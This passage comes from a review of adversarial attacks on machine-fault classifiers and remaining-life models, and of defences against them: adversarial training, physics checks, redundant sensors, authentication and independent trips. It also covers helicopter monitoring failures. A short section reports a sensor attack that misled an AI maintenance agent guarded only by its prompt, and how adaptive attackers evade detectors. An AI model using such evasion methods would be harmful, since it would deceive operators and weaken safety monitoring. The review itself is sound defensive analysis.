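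Zhuo, Shardt and Ge (2022), in *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense*, restricted the attacker to a single variable. Their black-box attack succeeded almost as often on the Tennessee Eastman data as a leading white-box method that changed every variable, and more often than that method on a dataset of steel-plate defects. This matters because an intruder may control only one transmitter. However, changing one variable is not necessarily harder to notice than changing many, since the single change may have to be much larger.

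### Renaming a bearing fault is easier than hiding it

Chen and Yan (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, attacked six neural networks that classified vibration signals from the Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) bearings. The ten classes were one healthy state and nine faults, with three sizes in each of three places. Without an attack, every network was more than 99% accurate. When any wrong answer counted as a success, FGSM succeeded in 66% to 98% of cases on average, depending on the network, and PGD in 92% to nearly 100%.

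These rates are of little use for judging safety. An attacker who wants the machine to fail has to make the model classify it as healthy, but most of the wrong answers may have been other faults, in which case the crew would probably replace the bearing anyway. The errors were concentrated in a few fault classes, and Chen and Yan describe changes from one fault to another as easy and changes from faulty to normal as difficult.

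Attacks that aimed for a particular class were much less successful. PGD reached the chosen class in 97% of cases on one network, but in only 0% to 31% on the other five. Those five may still be vulnerable. On one of them, PGD never succeeded while the simpler FGSM succeeded 19% of the time, which suggests that PGD was poorly tuned.

The changes were also larger than the paper's word "imperceptible" suggests. Chen and Yan report the base-10 logarithm of the signal's energy divided by the energy of the added change. For the PGD attacks in which any wrong answer counted as a success, the average was between 0.61 and 0.88, so the change had roughly an eighth to a quarter of the signal's energy and about 36% to 50% of its amplitude. A simple check on the vibration might well detect a change that large. FGSM made smaller changes, with 1% to 3% of the signal's energy, so the two methods' success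 rates can't be compared fairly.

The dataset's training and test windows almost certainly came from the same bearings, so the networks may have learned to recognise the recordings, as in the leaky tests described earlier. A classifier that relied instead on the calculated fault frequencies might be easier or harder to mislead.

### The same budget can mean different things

The budgets in these studies are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly. For example, a temperature sensor might read from 600 to 650 degrees, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees.

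| Budget ε | If 1 means the full range | If 1 means one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 degrees | 0.1 degrees |
| 0.025 | 1.25 degrees | 0.25 degrees |
| 0.3 | 15 degrees | 3 degrees |

Basak et al. and Zhou et al. scaled readings by their range, while Yan et al. scaled the engine data by standard deviation. For this sensor, the universal attack's limit of 0.01 would therefore allow a change twice as large as Yan et al.'s limit of 0.025.

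Mode and Hoque normalised their readings without specifying the scale. They chose a change of 0.3 to keep the attack stealthy, but if their scale runs from 0 to 1, that is nearly a third of each sensor's range. In a sensor that normally varies by 50 degrees, it would be a 15-degree error, which an operator would probably notice.

The budget would be more useful if it were expressed in physical units and compared with the sensor's ordinary noise and calibration error. If the sensor is accurate only to within one degree, a model that fails after a change of 0.1 degrees is a concern even without an attacker. If the model fails only after a change of 15 degrees, a simple check on the readings may be enough.

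### Could a real machine produce the altered readings?

Limiting the change to each reading does not guarantee that the readings make sense together. Suppose the compressor plant's software checks that temperature and outlet pressure rise and fall by the same amount on their 0-to-1 scales. The original attack lowered one and raised the other, so the check would expose it. An attacker who knows about the check can lower all three readings by 0.02 instead. The drop in temperature adds 1.6 days to the estimate and the drop in vibration adds 1.0, but the drop in pressure subtracts 0.6. The estimate rises only to 49 days, so the service goes ahead. To postpone it, the attacker would need a budget of 0.03, up from the 0.019 that was enough without the check.

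Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, build such relationships into the search. Their method looks for the smallest change **δ** that satisfies

minimise ½‖**δ**‖², subject to **g**(**x** + **δ**) ≤ **b** and a wrong classification,

where **g** and **b** describe the relationships that the readings must obey. An attack counts as successful only if it meets both conditions. On datasets from finance, computer networks, medicine and industrial systems, the method's success rate was 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points higher than that of the best existing method.

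These results suggest that a physical check makes an attack harder but not impossible. However, the attacker in this test knew the model and all the relationships. The researchers also describe a way to learn the relationships from data, which would help an attacker with plenty of past readings but no engineering documents.

Other recent tests use simpler limits. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) tested models that predict heat and flow in nuclear systems. It used an evolutionary search, which needs no gradients, to change one, three, five or ten of 102 inputs, and kept flow speeds between 4.25 and 4.77 metres per second, within the design range of 4.0 to 5.0. Such limits exclude absurd values, but may still allow a speed and a temperature that cannot occur together.

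A tester can also give implausible attacks less weight instead of forbidding them. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) reduce how much an attack counts toward the final score when the altered data are too far from the original. Their checks for invalid data mainly cover category errors, such as an entry that belongs to two categories at once. They demonstrated the method on network intrusion data. It would need checks on the physical relationships between sensors to be equally useful for machines.

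### From simulated engines to real equipment

In *Hierarchical Testing with Rabbit Optimization for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2025) used a model to predict the voltage decline of a real fuel cell, with measurements from about 1,020 hours on a test bench. The search program tried many small alterations to the measurements, within a permitted range for each variable, and kept the most damaging. With ε = 0.03, the model's *R*² fell from 0.995 to 0.484 in their example, and its root mean square error rose tenfold.

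That example is closer to a worst case than an average one, because the program starts from readings where the model seems most vulnerable. It uses the model's gradient to find those readings, so the test is not fully black-box, although the later search needs only the model's outputs. The researchers also averaged the measurements over time before altering them. An intruder at the sensor would need changes that survive this averaging, which would remove much of any rapid up-and-down pattern.

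*Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities* (2026) describes two ways to edit real bearing recordings from the CWRU and Paderborn datasets so that a classifier gives them a fault probability of 25%, 50% or 75%. The edits are meant to create borderline examples, which are rare in these datasets. But one of the methods adjusts each signal towards the target probability while keeping it close to the original, which is almost the same calculation as an adversarial attack.

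Some models have held up better. *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025) reports that the uncertainty bands of two models with built-in physical constraints did not widen sharply as ε rose from 0.01 to 1.0. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one bearing and a one-step attack, and iterative attacks did roughly twice as much damage in Mode and Hoque's tests. Narrow bands are also useful only if they still contain the true remaining life.

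Researchers have paid less attention to the effect on maintenance decisions than to the effect on model error. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) measured how a universal sensor attack affected the decisions of an AI maintenance agent for simulated engines. The attack succeeded 54% of the time when the agent's only protection was in its prompt.

None of these studies attacked a monitoring system in service. Such a system may round, filter or average readings before the model receives them, and an engineer may compare the model's forecast with an inspection before changing the maintenance schedule. These steps could weaken an attack, but the published error rates don't include their effect. An operator could measure it by injecting altered readings into a copy of the complete system and counting how many maintenance decisions change.

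## Defending the models and checking what they report

Training a model on deliberately altered readings makes it harder to mislead, but often makes it less accurate on ordinary readings. Many defences also work well only until the attacker takes them into account. In a 2026 test on simulated engines, a check based on the physics of wear withstood such an attacker much better than two common alternatives, but slow, persistent manipulation still got past it more than half the time.

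### Training on altered readings

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data, with their correct labels. A program alters some of the training readings to mislead the current model, and training then adjusts the model to reduce

*L* = *l*(*f*(**x**), *y*) + λ × *l*(*f*(**x′**), *y*).

Here *f* is the model, **x** the original readings, **x′** the altered ones and *y* the correct label. The function *l* measures the model's error, and λ sets how much the altered readings count.

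Ordinary accuracy can fall because small changes can cancel some of the evidence that a model would otherwise use. Suppose a classifier has one strong feature, which averages 1.5 in faulty machines and −1.5 in healthy ones, and 400 weak features, which average 0.1 and −0.1. Each feature has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and half the machines are faulty. The best rule using all 401 features is right 99.4% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the strong feature alone.

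If an attacker can move every feature by 0.2, the weak features indicate the wrong class. The full rule's accuracy falls to 21%, while the strong feature still gives the right answer 90.3% of the time. Adversarial training therefore makes a model rely more on the strong feature, which lowers its accuracy by six percentage points when nobody is attacking.

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Pozdnyakov and colleagues measured how adversarial training affects accuracy, using a larger dataset from the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant with 100 runs of each of 28 faults. Their convolutional network was 90% accurate with ordinary training. Adding one-step (FGSM) adversarial examples to the training data, with changes all limited to 0.1 standard deviations, did not reduce accuracy on unaltered data, but it did not protect the network against changes of 0.05 or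 0.2 either. Adding iterated (PGD) examples with a range of limits up to 0.3 protected the network throughout that range but cut its accuracy on unaltered data to 77%.

That is a high price for a plant that rarely comes under attack. Against PGD changes of up to 0.15 standard deviations, the ordinary network was 36% accurate and the adversarially trained one 75%. If an attacker alters a share *q* of the inputs, the two networks are equally accurate when

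0.90 − 0.54*q* = 0.77 − 0.02*q*,

which gives a *q* of 25%. The break-even share could be much lower if the errors that an attacker causes are more expensive than ordinary ones.

Adversarial training does not always reduce accuracy so much. When Arunkumar and colleagues applied it to a model that estimates remaining useful life (RUL), the model's root mean square error on unaltered engine data rose only from 13.5 to 14.1 cycles.

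Adversarial training might also help with ordinary sensor faults, although Adams and colleagues doubted that it represents them well. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), its effect was inconsistent across four datasets. It reduced the damage from faulty readings most clearly on two datasets with a single quantity to predict. Rescaling each window by its own mean and standard deviation, another common technique, made forecasts more vulnerable to drifting and stuck sensors on all four.

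### Comparing defences on a simulated plant

Pozdnyakov and colleagues also tested four other defences:

- An autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild clean readings from noisy ones, processes the data before the classifier receives them.
- Quantisation rounds each reading to one of a fixed number of levels, 32 in the main test, which removes many small changes.
- Gradient regularisation penalises the model during training if small changes to its input have a large effect on its output.
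- In distillation, a second network learns to reproduce the first one's probabilities after temperature scaling has made them less extreme.

They then combined one-step adversarial training with quantisation to 256 levels. The table gives the convolutional network's accuracy when each reading can change by up to 0.15 standard deviations. The substitute attack calculates FGSM changes on another network trained to imitate the target. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error.

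| Defence | No attack | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | Substitute | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 47% | 37% | 36% | 40% | 31% |
| Adversarial training | 77% | 76% | 75% | 75% | 76% | 75% |
| Autoencoder | 77% | 74% | 71% | 73% | 66% | 70% |
| Quantisation | 82% | 57% | 39% | 42% | 44% | 77% |
| Gradient regularisation | – | 78% | 30% | 32% | 44% | 22% |
| Distillation | – | 47% | 87% | 81% | 32% | 32% |
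| Combination | 89% | 78% | 76% | 48% | 74% | 81% |

The random-noise column provides the comparison missing from the earlier attacks by Yan and colleagues and by Mode and Hoque. Noise alone cut the unprotected network's accuracy from 90% to 47%, so most of the damage at this budget does not require an attacker. A plant with noisy sensors might therefore benefit from some of these defences even if nobody attacks it. Choosing the changes carefully matters more at smaller budgets. At 0.03 standard deviations, accuracy was 83% with random noise and 49% with FGSM.

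Distillation appeared very effective against FGSM and PGD, which both follow the network's gradient. But the distilled network was only 32% accurate against the substitute attack, worse than with no defence. That attacker knows less about the model, so it should not be able to do more damage. The likely explanation is that distillation makes the gradient hard to follow but leaves the network about as sensitive as before. Distillation also gave no protection against random noise.

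The combination kept almost all of the ordinary accuracy and did well against most attacks, but not against PGD. Pozdnyakov and colleagues name large PGD changes as the one exception, but the substitute attack also reduced its accuracy, to 54%, on a simpler network. They chose the settings for each defence using the convolutional network, so the table may somewhat overstate how well the defences work. They also counted every wrong label equally, so the figures do not show how often an attack made a fault look like normal operation.

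### Wind turbines and microgrids

Tusher, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-attack resilient data-driven approaches for early fault prediction system for wind turbines*, used 11 months of records from a 3-megawatt offshore turbine in Ireland to predict faults 30 minutes ahead. In part of the test data, they raised wind-speed readings by 40%, 60% or 80%, either in several consecutive records or in single records. For adversarial training, they added examples of both kinds with 60% increases.

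The table gives accuracy with 80% increases. The LSTM is a recurrent network, and XGBoost is a program for training boosted decision trees.

| Model | No attack | Longer changes, ordinary training | Longer changes, adversarial training | Brief changes, ordinary training | Brief changes, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 94.3% | 80.3% | 93.7% | 80.2% | 93.7% |
| Random forest | 99.3% | 93.1% | 99.2% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
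| XGBoost | 99.0% | 96.3% | 99.0% | 96.2% | 96.1% |

Adversarial training restored almost all of the LSTM's accuracy. It also helped the tree-based models when the changes were longer, but made little or no difference when they were brief. The paper's conclusion that adversarially trained XGBoost stayed above 98.9% accuracy even under severe attack is true only for the longer changes. With a mixture of longer and brief changes, the model's accuracy was 96.1%, the same as with ordinary training.

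Tusher and colleagues also put an autoencoder in front of the LSTM. This kept accuracy at about 89% during the attacks, but lowered it from 94.3% to 90.1% when there was no attack. Adversarial training did not lower accuracy on unattacked data here, perhaps because the researchers multiplied readings by a fixed factor and did not search for the most damaging change. For the same reason, the results show more about tolerance of crude errors than about resistance to a capable attacker.

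Only 1.1% of the turbine records preceded a fault. To balance the classes, the researchers created artificial fault records by interpolating between similar real ones. They apparently did this before they split the data into training and test sets, so near-copies of training records may have ended up in the test set. If half of the test cases were faults, XGBoost's results without an attack imply a false alarm rate of about 2%. At that rate, if only 1.1% of cases were faults, as in the original data, only about 35% of its alarms would be correct.

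*Cyber-Resilient Fault Diagnosis Methodology in Inverter-Based Resource-Dominated Microgrids with Single-Point Measurement* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) simulates a microgrid, a small local electricity network. It has four inverters, which convert power from sources such as solar panels and batteries, and 24 possible switch faults. The model has to identify the fault from the voltage and power at a single point. Its inputs are fractional derivatives, which bring out rapid changes and slow drifts in the signal. Training moves from easier to harder attacks and gives extra weight to the hardest examples.

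| Method | No attack | Constant offset | Noise | Stale readings | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 96.7% | 96.6% | 94.0% | 92.8% | 95.7% |
| No extra weight on hard examples | 95.1% | 94.3% | 90.2% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| No fractional derivatives | 93.8% | 92.6% | 88.1% | 85.3% | 90.4% |
| Random forest | 93.5% | 93.1% | 88.2% | 83.2% | 91.5% |

The full method did best in every column, but no version left out adversarial training alone, so its contribution is hard to tell. The model had also trained on the same four types of attack it faced in the test.

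The 95.7% accuracy under replay doesn't show that the method could withstand an attack like Stuxnet, which replaced all the data with a recording of normal operation. Data replaced in this way would contain no evidence of the fault, and no model could diagnose it. The replayed data in this test must have kept some trace of the fault.

### Overruling predictions that look wrong

A defender could look for suspicious inputs and reverse the model's answers on them, instead of changing how the model trains. Echauz and colleagues show how this can backfire. They call an input "turbid" if the model misclassifies it and "clear" otherwise. Turbid inputs include both successful adversarial examples and ordinary inputs that the model gets wrong.

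Their main example is a detector whose score *s* is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10. In terms of machine monitoring, the probability of a fault is 1/(1 + exp(−*s*)), and the best rule is to answer "faulty" above zero and "healthy" below it. Their argument runs as follows, with the numbers scaled to 1,000 inputs:

1. The rule gets 931 inputs right and 69 wrong. Most of the mistakes have scores near zero, where the two classes overlap.
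2. The defender builds a second detector to recognise turbid inputs, designed for conditions in which half of all inputs are turbid. It flags every score between −2.6 and 2.6.
3. In normal operation, 260 inputs have scores in that range. The original rule gets 198 of them right and 62 wrong.
4. Reversing all 260 answers corrects 62 mistakes and creates 198 new ones. Accuracy falls from 0.93 to just over 0.79.

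As with false alarms, the trouble is that mistakes are rare. Most inputs that look like mistakes are ones the model got right.

Echauz and colleagues conclude that protecting a model against isolated adversarial inputs is misguided. Their argument is convincing if a second detector uses only the original score, since the original rule already makes the best use of that score. The argument is less convincing if the second detector has other evidence, such as a reading from another sensor, or if it passes the case to a person instead of reversing the answer.

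Reversing answers can make sense during a sustained attack. Suppose half of all inputs are now turbid, with scores that still cluster near zero. The original rule is then right only 50% of the time, and it is usually wrong between −2.6 and 2.6. The defender can collect recent inputs with known labels, re-estimate the distribution of scores for healthy and faulty cases, and calculate new fault probabilities with Bayes' rule:

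P(faulty | *s*) = *p*(*s* | faulty) P(faulty) / [*p*(*s* | faulty) P(faulty) + *p*(*s* | healthy) P(healthy)].

In the example, the new probabilities reverse the answers between −2.6 and 2.6. This raises accuracy from 50% to about 84%, still short of the original 93%. When the attack ends, the defender has to restore the original rule, or accuracy falls to 79% as before.

Echauz and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits and malware, not on machinery. With the digits, reversing answers in normal conditions raised the false positive rate almost tenfold. In the malware test, adding 1,036 adversarial files to 4,000 ordinary ones reduced the detector's performance to roughly chance. Re-estimating the score distributions restored part of that performance. They used a weak detector to make these effects easier to see.

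A defender who has no labels could also look for an attack by checking whether unusually many scores fall near the threshold. This check would have missed the adversarial files in the malware test, because their scores were far from the threshold.

The need for true labels is a serious obstacle in machine monitoring. Echauz and colleagues write that labels in computer security take from less than a second to several days to arrive. Confirming a bearing fault may require taking the machine apart. Faults are also scarce. The US Army expected to find about five badly worn swashplate bearings a year, far too few to re-estimate a distribution of scores during an attack.

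In theory, the repair can also fail when faults are rare. In the same example, with half of the inputs turbid, it does not work if fewer than about 7% of cases are positive. Faults in monitored machines are usually rarer than that, so the defender could only adjust the threshold.

### Checking readings and estimates against physics

Physics can provide evidence that a model's score leaves out. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) describes detection methods that compare sensor readings with the values a mathematical model of the process predicts. In a pump, for instance, the power delivered to the water equals the pressure rise times the flow. A rise of 300 kilopascals at 0.02 cubic metres a second takes 6 kilowatts, so a motor drawing 8 kilowatts implies an efficiency of 75%. If the readings implied an efficiency of 110%, at least one would be wrong.

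Such a check forces an intruder to alter several readings consistently, but *Grounds for Suspicion* warns that someone who knows the system well enough can do so. One countermeasure is physical watermarking, in which the controller adds small random variations to its commands and checks that the sensor readings respond. Sensor readings recorded on an earlier day and replayed would not contain the right responses. But variations large enough to detect reliably may disturb the process more than a safety-critical plant can accept.

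Arunkumar and colleagues check the model's RUL estimate instead of the individual readings. An engine's remaining life cannot rise without a repair, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle. The "at most" allows for engines still at the usual cap of 125 cycles. Their check, called ConfGuard, works roughly as follows:

1. Take up to 30 of the engine's most recent accepted estimates.
2. Subtract from each the number of cycles that have passed since then, except where the engine may still be at the cap.
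3. Find the median of the results, which is the remaining life that the engine should have now.
4. Accept the new estimate if it is close enough to the median. Otherwise, pass the case to a person and leave the estimate out of the history.

If the median is 70 cycles and the tolerance is 20, the check accepts estimates from 50 to 90. A simpler check might require only that the estimate lie between 0 and 125, which would accept 110 for an engine with 10 cycles left.

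The tolerance is necessary because estimates fluctuate even when the data are unaltered. Arunkumar and colleagues set it using complete histories from other engines, aiming to flag no more than 5% of an unaltered engine's windows on average. This requires at least 19 histories, and a 1% target would require 99. On the simplest C-MAPSS engines, the check flagged 2.7% of unaltered windows. As with conformal prediction, the guarantee holds only if the new engines resemble those used for calibration.

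After a repair, the operator would have to clear the history, because remaining life has increased. The rule also does not carry over directly to classifiers, since a fault probability can rise or fall and always lies between 0 and 1. An engineer could write a similar rule for some faults, though Arunkumar and colleagues did not test one. For example, a cracked bearing ring does not heal, so a diagnosis that returns to healthy without a repair warrants an inspection.

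### When the attacker knows the defence

A defence can look much stronger than it is if it is tested only against attacks that weren't designed to get around it. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore also tested each defence against an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and what its thresholds are. The last two columns of the table show how often an attack made a healthy simulated engine appear to need immediate maintenance.

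| Defence | Unaltered windows flagged | Fixed attack | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70.2% | – |
| Adversarial training | – | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Flagging uncertain estimates | 5.0% | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Statistical detector (Mahalanobis distance) | 1.9% | 0.0% | 50.4% |
| Physics check | 2.7% | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The statistical detector was the better choice against the fixed attack, since it stopped every false alarm and flagged fewer unaltered windows than the physics check. But it failed on half of the healthy windows against the adaptive attacker, because it limits how unusual the readings may look but not how far the estimate may move. The median change in the estimate that escaped detection was 54 cycles. The physics check limits that change directly, which leaves little room even for an attacker who knows the threshold.

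The 4.6% figure applies to a single manipulation of an engine whose history has not been tampered with. Under slow, persistent manipulation, false alarms reached 63.8% of healthy windows even with the physics check. The check adds each estimate it accepts to the history it uses to judge later ones, so manipulated estimates gradually corrupt that history. This test assumed an unusually capable attacker, so 63.8% is closer to a worst case than a forecast. Arunkumar and colleagues do not give a comparable figure for adversarial training or the statistical detector.

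Another defense is to update the history only at inspections, when a person can confirm the engine's condition. False alarms under persistent manipulation fell to 48.0% with an inspection every 25 cycles, but rose to 65.5% with one every 50 cycles because the last confirmed condition was too old to be useful. Frequent inspections would also remove some of the savings the monitoring is supposed to provide.

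An attacker may instead want to hide a failing engine. On the simplest engines, a single manipulation could hide 15.1% of windows close to failure when only a fixed-range check was used, and none when the physics check was used. Persistent manipulation succeeded in 22.1% of cases with or without the physics check. Arunkumar and colleagues explain that the model itself was the main limit on the attack, which could not raise its estimates very far. Zhou and colleagues found the reverse on their model, where raising the estimate was easier than lowering it. An operator therefore needs to test attacks in both directions on the model in use.

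The physics check did less well on harder data. On simulated engines with six operating conditions, a single manipulation could hide 9.9% of the windows close to failure. On data from an air compressor on the Porto metro, it could hide 18.3%, and the check also flagged 7.5% of unaltered windows. The compressor data included only two failures, too few to calibrate the check properly.

An attacker can also try to overwhelm the people who review flagged cases. In another test, manipulation sent 96.1% of cases to human review. The model made no wrong maintenance decisions in those cases, but it was of almost no use. If each review takes half an hour of a planner's time, at an assumed cost of $45, review costs an average of about $43 per decision. Such an attack would be easy to notice, because the check normally flags only a few per cent of cases. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest treating a sudden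 rise in reviews as a sign of attack, but they have not tested this.

A sound test of any defence should include an attacker who tailors the attack to get around it and one who keeps attacking for a long time. It should also include random noise and simpler attacks, which exposed the weakness of distillation.

### Redundant sensors

Extra sensors make it harder to falsify a measurement. With three sensors on the same bearing, software can use the middle reading. If two untouched sensors read 70°C and 71°C, an intruder who controls the third cannot move the middle reading outside that range. With only two sensors, software can detect a disagreement but cannot identify which sensor is wrong.

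The benefit of extra sensors depends on how they are connected. If an intruder has an independent 1% chance of taking over each of three sensors, the chance of controlling at least two is about 0.03%. But if all three send their data through one gateway, which the intruder has a 1% chance of taking over, the chance is at least 1%. Separate wiring or a separate network may add more protection than a fourth sensor on the same gateway.

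As with false alarms, a different kind of sensor confirms a reading better than another of the same type. Any comparison must allow for normal disagreement between sensors, and an intruder can hide a small change within that allowance. Changes of up to 2% of a sensor's range badly misled Zhou and colleagues' models, and on a sensor with a 50-degree range, 2% is one degree.

Software can also estimate a missing or doubtful reading from the other sensors. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) describes training a model for this by removing a random set of sensors from each training example, so that the model learns to work with whatever data remain. With *C* sensors, there are 2^*C* − 1 possible sets of working sensors, or 1,023 for ten sensors. Something other than the model must first decide which sensor to ignore, and the method offers little protection if an intruder has altered the remaining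 sensors consistently.

### Authenticated data

Authentication lets a receiver check who sent a message and whether anyone changed it on the way. In a common method, the sensor and the receiving computer share a secret key. The sensor uses the key and the reading to calculate a short code, which it sends with the reading. An intruder without the key can change the reading but cannot calculate the matching code. Adding a counter or the time to each message also lets the receiver reject old messages that an intruder resends.

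Authenticating messages would block many of the attacks in the previous section if the intruder had access only to the network, but many plants don't do it. In February 2026, CISA published guidance on the reasons, based on interviews with plant owners and operators, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026). MeriTalk quotes the agency as saying many operators still use old industrial protocols without basic authentication, although secure versions have existed for more than two decades.

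Cost and the fear of interrupting production are two of the obstacles to adopting secure operational technology (OT) protocols. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* describes a cheaper option, in which a gateway adds authentication to messages from older equipment. But an intruder between the sensor and the gateway could alter a reading before the gateway authenticates it, and the receiver would accept the false value as genuine.

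Authentication also cannot show that a reading is accurate. A loose accelerometer sends authentic messages with wrong values, and so does a sensor that someone has heated or moved. An intruder who controls the receiving computer can alter the data after the check. Data in a historical database can also be altered after the check, and changed labels could poison the next round of training.

### Independent trips

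A trip stops a machine when a measurement passes a fixed limit, whatever the PHM model reports, but it must be independent of the system under attack. Arunkumar and colleagues say that their own check likewise protects nothing if an attacker can reach it, so they recommend running it on a separate, trusted system instead of alongside the AI agent it supervises.

A reliable trip also changes how sensitive the classifier needs to be. In the earlier pump example, a missed failure cost $495,000 more than one caught in time, and the best alarm threshold was 1%. Suppose a trip limits that extra cost to $60,000 but fails to act in one case out of 100. The expected extra cost of a missed fault is then

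0.99 × $60,000 + 0.01 × $495,000 = $64,350.

If an inspection costs $5,000, the best threshold rises to about 7%. The crew would have fewer false alarms to investigate, and an attacker would gain less by hiding a fault.

If someone who falsifies the model's data can also disable the trip, the 1% failure rate no longer applies, and a hidden fault can again cost $495,000. The operator has to test the trip regularly, because it rarely acts and can fail without anyone noticing.

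A trip usually acts late, when the temperature or vibration is already dangerous, so it cannot give a crew the weeks of warning they need to order parts and schedule the repair. An intruder who reaches the trip's sensor could also make the trip stop a healthy machine.

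## Getting a monitoring system accepted for safety use

An operator can add a monitoring system to its existing inspections fairly easily, but needs much stronger evidence to replace an inspection with it. Helicopter gearboxes are the best-documented example, because a gearbox failure can bring down the aircraft and North Sea operators have monitored gearbox vibration since the early 1990s. The monitoring systems in the four accidents below compared vibration measurements with set limits and did not use machine learning, so the accidents are better evidence of how monitoring fails in practice than of how a learned classifier would perform.

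### A failed sensor

On 8 September 1997, the Super Puma helicopter LN-OPG crashed in the Norwegian Sea, killing all 12 people on board. *Loss of AS332L1 LN-OPG off Brønnøysund, Norway, 8 September 1997*, an article by the consultancy Aerossurance based on the official report, traces the accident to cracks in the coupling between the right engine and the main gearbox. The drive shaft broke, the engine's power turbine sped up until its discs burst, and the debris cut the flying controls.

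The helicopter had a health and usage monitoring system (HUMS), but the accelerometer closest to the coupling had failed on 21 June, 18 days after installation. The operator did not order a replacement until 24 August, and the helicopter flew about 430 hours without the sensor. The Norwegian investigators believed that a working sensor could have revealed the problem in time to prevent the accident.

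Sensors further away recorded rising vibration, in one case over about 160 flying hours. The engine sensors had no alarm limits, because engineers used their data only to investigate alarms from elsewhere. The gearbox sensors had limits suited to the parts they were meant to monitor, and the readings stayed below those limits. A model that combined data from the sensors might have detected several readings rising together, but replacing the broken accelerometer would have been much simpler. After the accident, operators agreed on standards for maintaining HUMS, and the UK made such requirements compulsory from 2000.

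The engine also had an independent trip, which should have shut it down when the turbine exceeded 120% of its rated speed. But the failing drive shaft damaged the speed sensors that the trip relied on. The loss of their signal disabled the trip and caused the engine's controller to increase power.

### A fault the vibration system could not see

Two later Super Puma accidents began in the planet gears, which circle a central gear inside the main gearbox. G-REDL crashed off Scotland on 1 April 2009, killing 16 people (UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch [AAIB], 2009). LN-OJF crashed near Turøy, Norway, on 29 April 2016, killing 13 (Accident Investigation Board Norway, 2018).

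Aerossurance's *Super Puma Epicyclic Gear Health Monitoring Background*, which draws on a preliminary report on the helicopter LN-OJF, explains why these gears are hard to monitor. The vibration from a damaged planet bearing is faint, fades with distance, and is much quieter than the meshing gear teeth. The bearing also moves around the gearbox. On LN-OJF's model, a single accelerometer covered both sets of planet gears. The manufacturer relied mainly on magnetic plugs in the oil system, which catch flakes of metal from a damaged gear.

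A plug on G-REDL did catch a metal particle 36 flying hours before the accident. AAIB's *Aircraft Accident Report 2/2011* (2011) found that nobody recognised the particle as a sign of gear damage during the actions that followed, and that the existing detection methods gave no further indication. A ring of magnets inside the gearbox had also made debris less likely to reach the plug. FlightGlobal reported that HUMS had recorded signals from the plug that were not picked up on the ground. The accident therefore involved both a missed warning and a fault that the vibration system could not detect.

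The data from LN-OJF gave even less warning. The manufacturer, Airbus Helicopters, reviewed data from more than 150 flying hours and found no clear trend or abnormal vibration. The company had an interest in that finding, but the finding is consistent with CAA data from 1991 to 1997, in which HUMS had its lowest success rate on this type of gear. Data from the final flight were lost because the system saved them only at shutdown.

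The magnetic plugs on LN-OJF had little chance of catching enough metal to require the gearbox's removal. The rules called for removal after 50 square millimetres in total, or after a single particle above a certain size, such as 2 square millimetres. The investigators estimated that the gear shed up to 28 square millimetres of flakes before it broke up. In tests after the G-REDL accident, the plugs caught about 12% of the debris and an electronic debris monitor detected 39%. At those rates, the plugs would have caught at most about 3.4 square millimetres on LN-OJF and a monitor would have detected at most about 11, both well below the limit for the total.

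The vibration system on LN-OJF had some limits fixed by the manufacturer and others that Aerossurance calls "learned". The learned limits were simple statistics based on the mean and standard deviation of each indicator, typically over the first 25 flying hours after a part was installed. For example, if a limit is set three standard deviations above the mean, a healthy bearing that averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2 gets a limit of 16. If someone installs a damaged bearing that averages 20 with the same standard deviation, the limit becomes 26, and the damage looks normal.

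Machine learning probably would not have helped LN-OJF if the recorded vibration contained no sign of the fault. A sensor closer to the gear might have helped. Researchers at Cranfield University mounted one on a planet gear and found that it detected damage better than external sensors, but it needed further development before entering service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) instead withdrew the more highly stressed of two planet gear designs, shortened the permitted life of the other and required closer checks for debris.

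### A warning that came too late

On 28 December 2016 a Sikorsky S-92A registered G-WNSR lost tail rotor control while landing on a North Sea platform. It spun about 180 degrees and stopped near the edge of the deck, but nobody was hurt. AAIB's *Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR* (2026), which updates the responses to its recommendations, explains that a tail rotor bearing had failed. HUMS had recorded vibration above the limits for that bearing the day before. The engineer who reviewed the data overnight noticed an anomaly but missed these readings, partly because of how the software displayed them.

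HUMS recorded more such readings on the first flight the next day. The crew could not see them, and nobody was due to download them until the helicopter returned to Aberdeen. HUMS had detected the fault twice, but neither warning led to an inspection.

The AAIB recommended near real-time analysis and showing the crew any reading above a limit, at least before take-off and after landing. EASA revised its guidance in December 2024 but did not require this. It argued that a system reliable enough to tell pilots to land immediately is very difficult to design, and that such a landing can itself be dangerous. If a fleet made 100,000 flights a year and the alarm were wrong once in 10,000 flights, pilots would make ten needless emergency landings a year, some of them on the sea.

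That is a good argument against alarms in flight, but the AAIB had limited its minimum request to the time before take-off and after landing. A false alarm at those times would usually cause a delay and an inspection, although it could strand a helicopter on a platform with no engineer. EASA and the manufacturers in its rulemaking group considered the requirement unjustified and potentially counterproductive, and the AAIB rated the response "Not Adequate".

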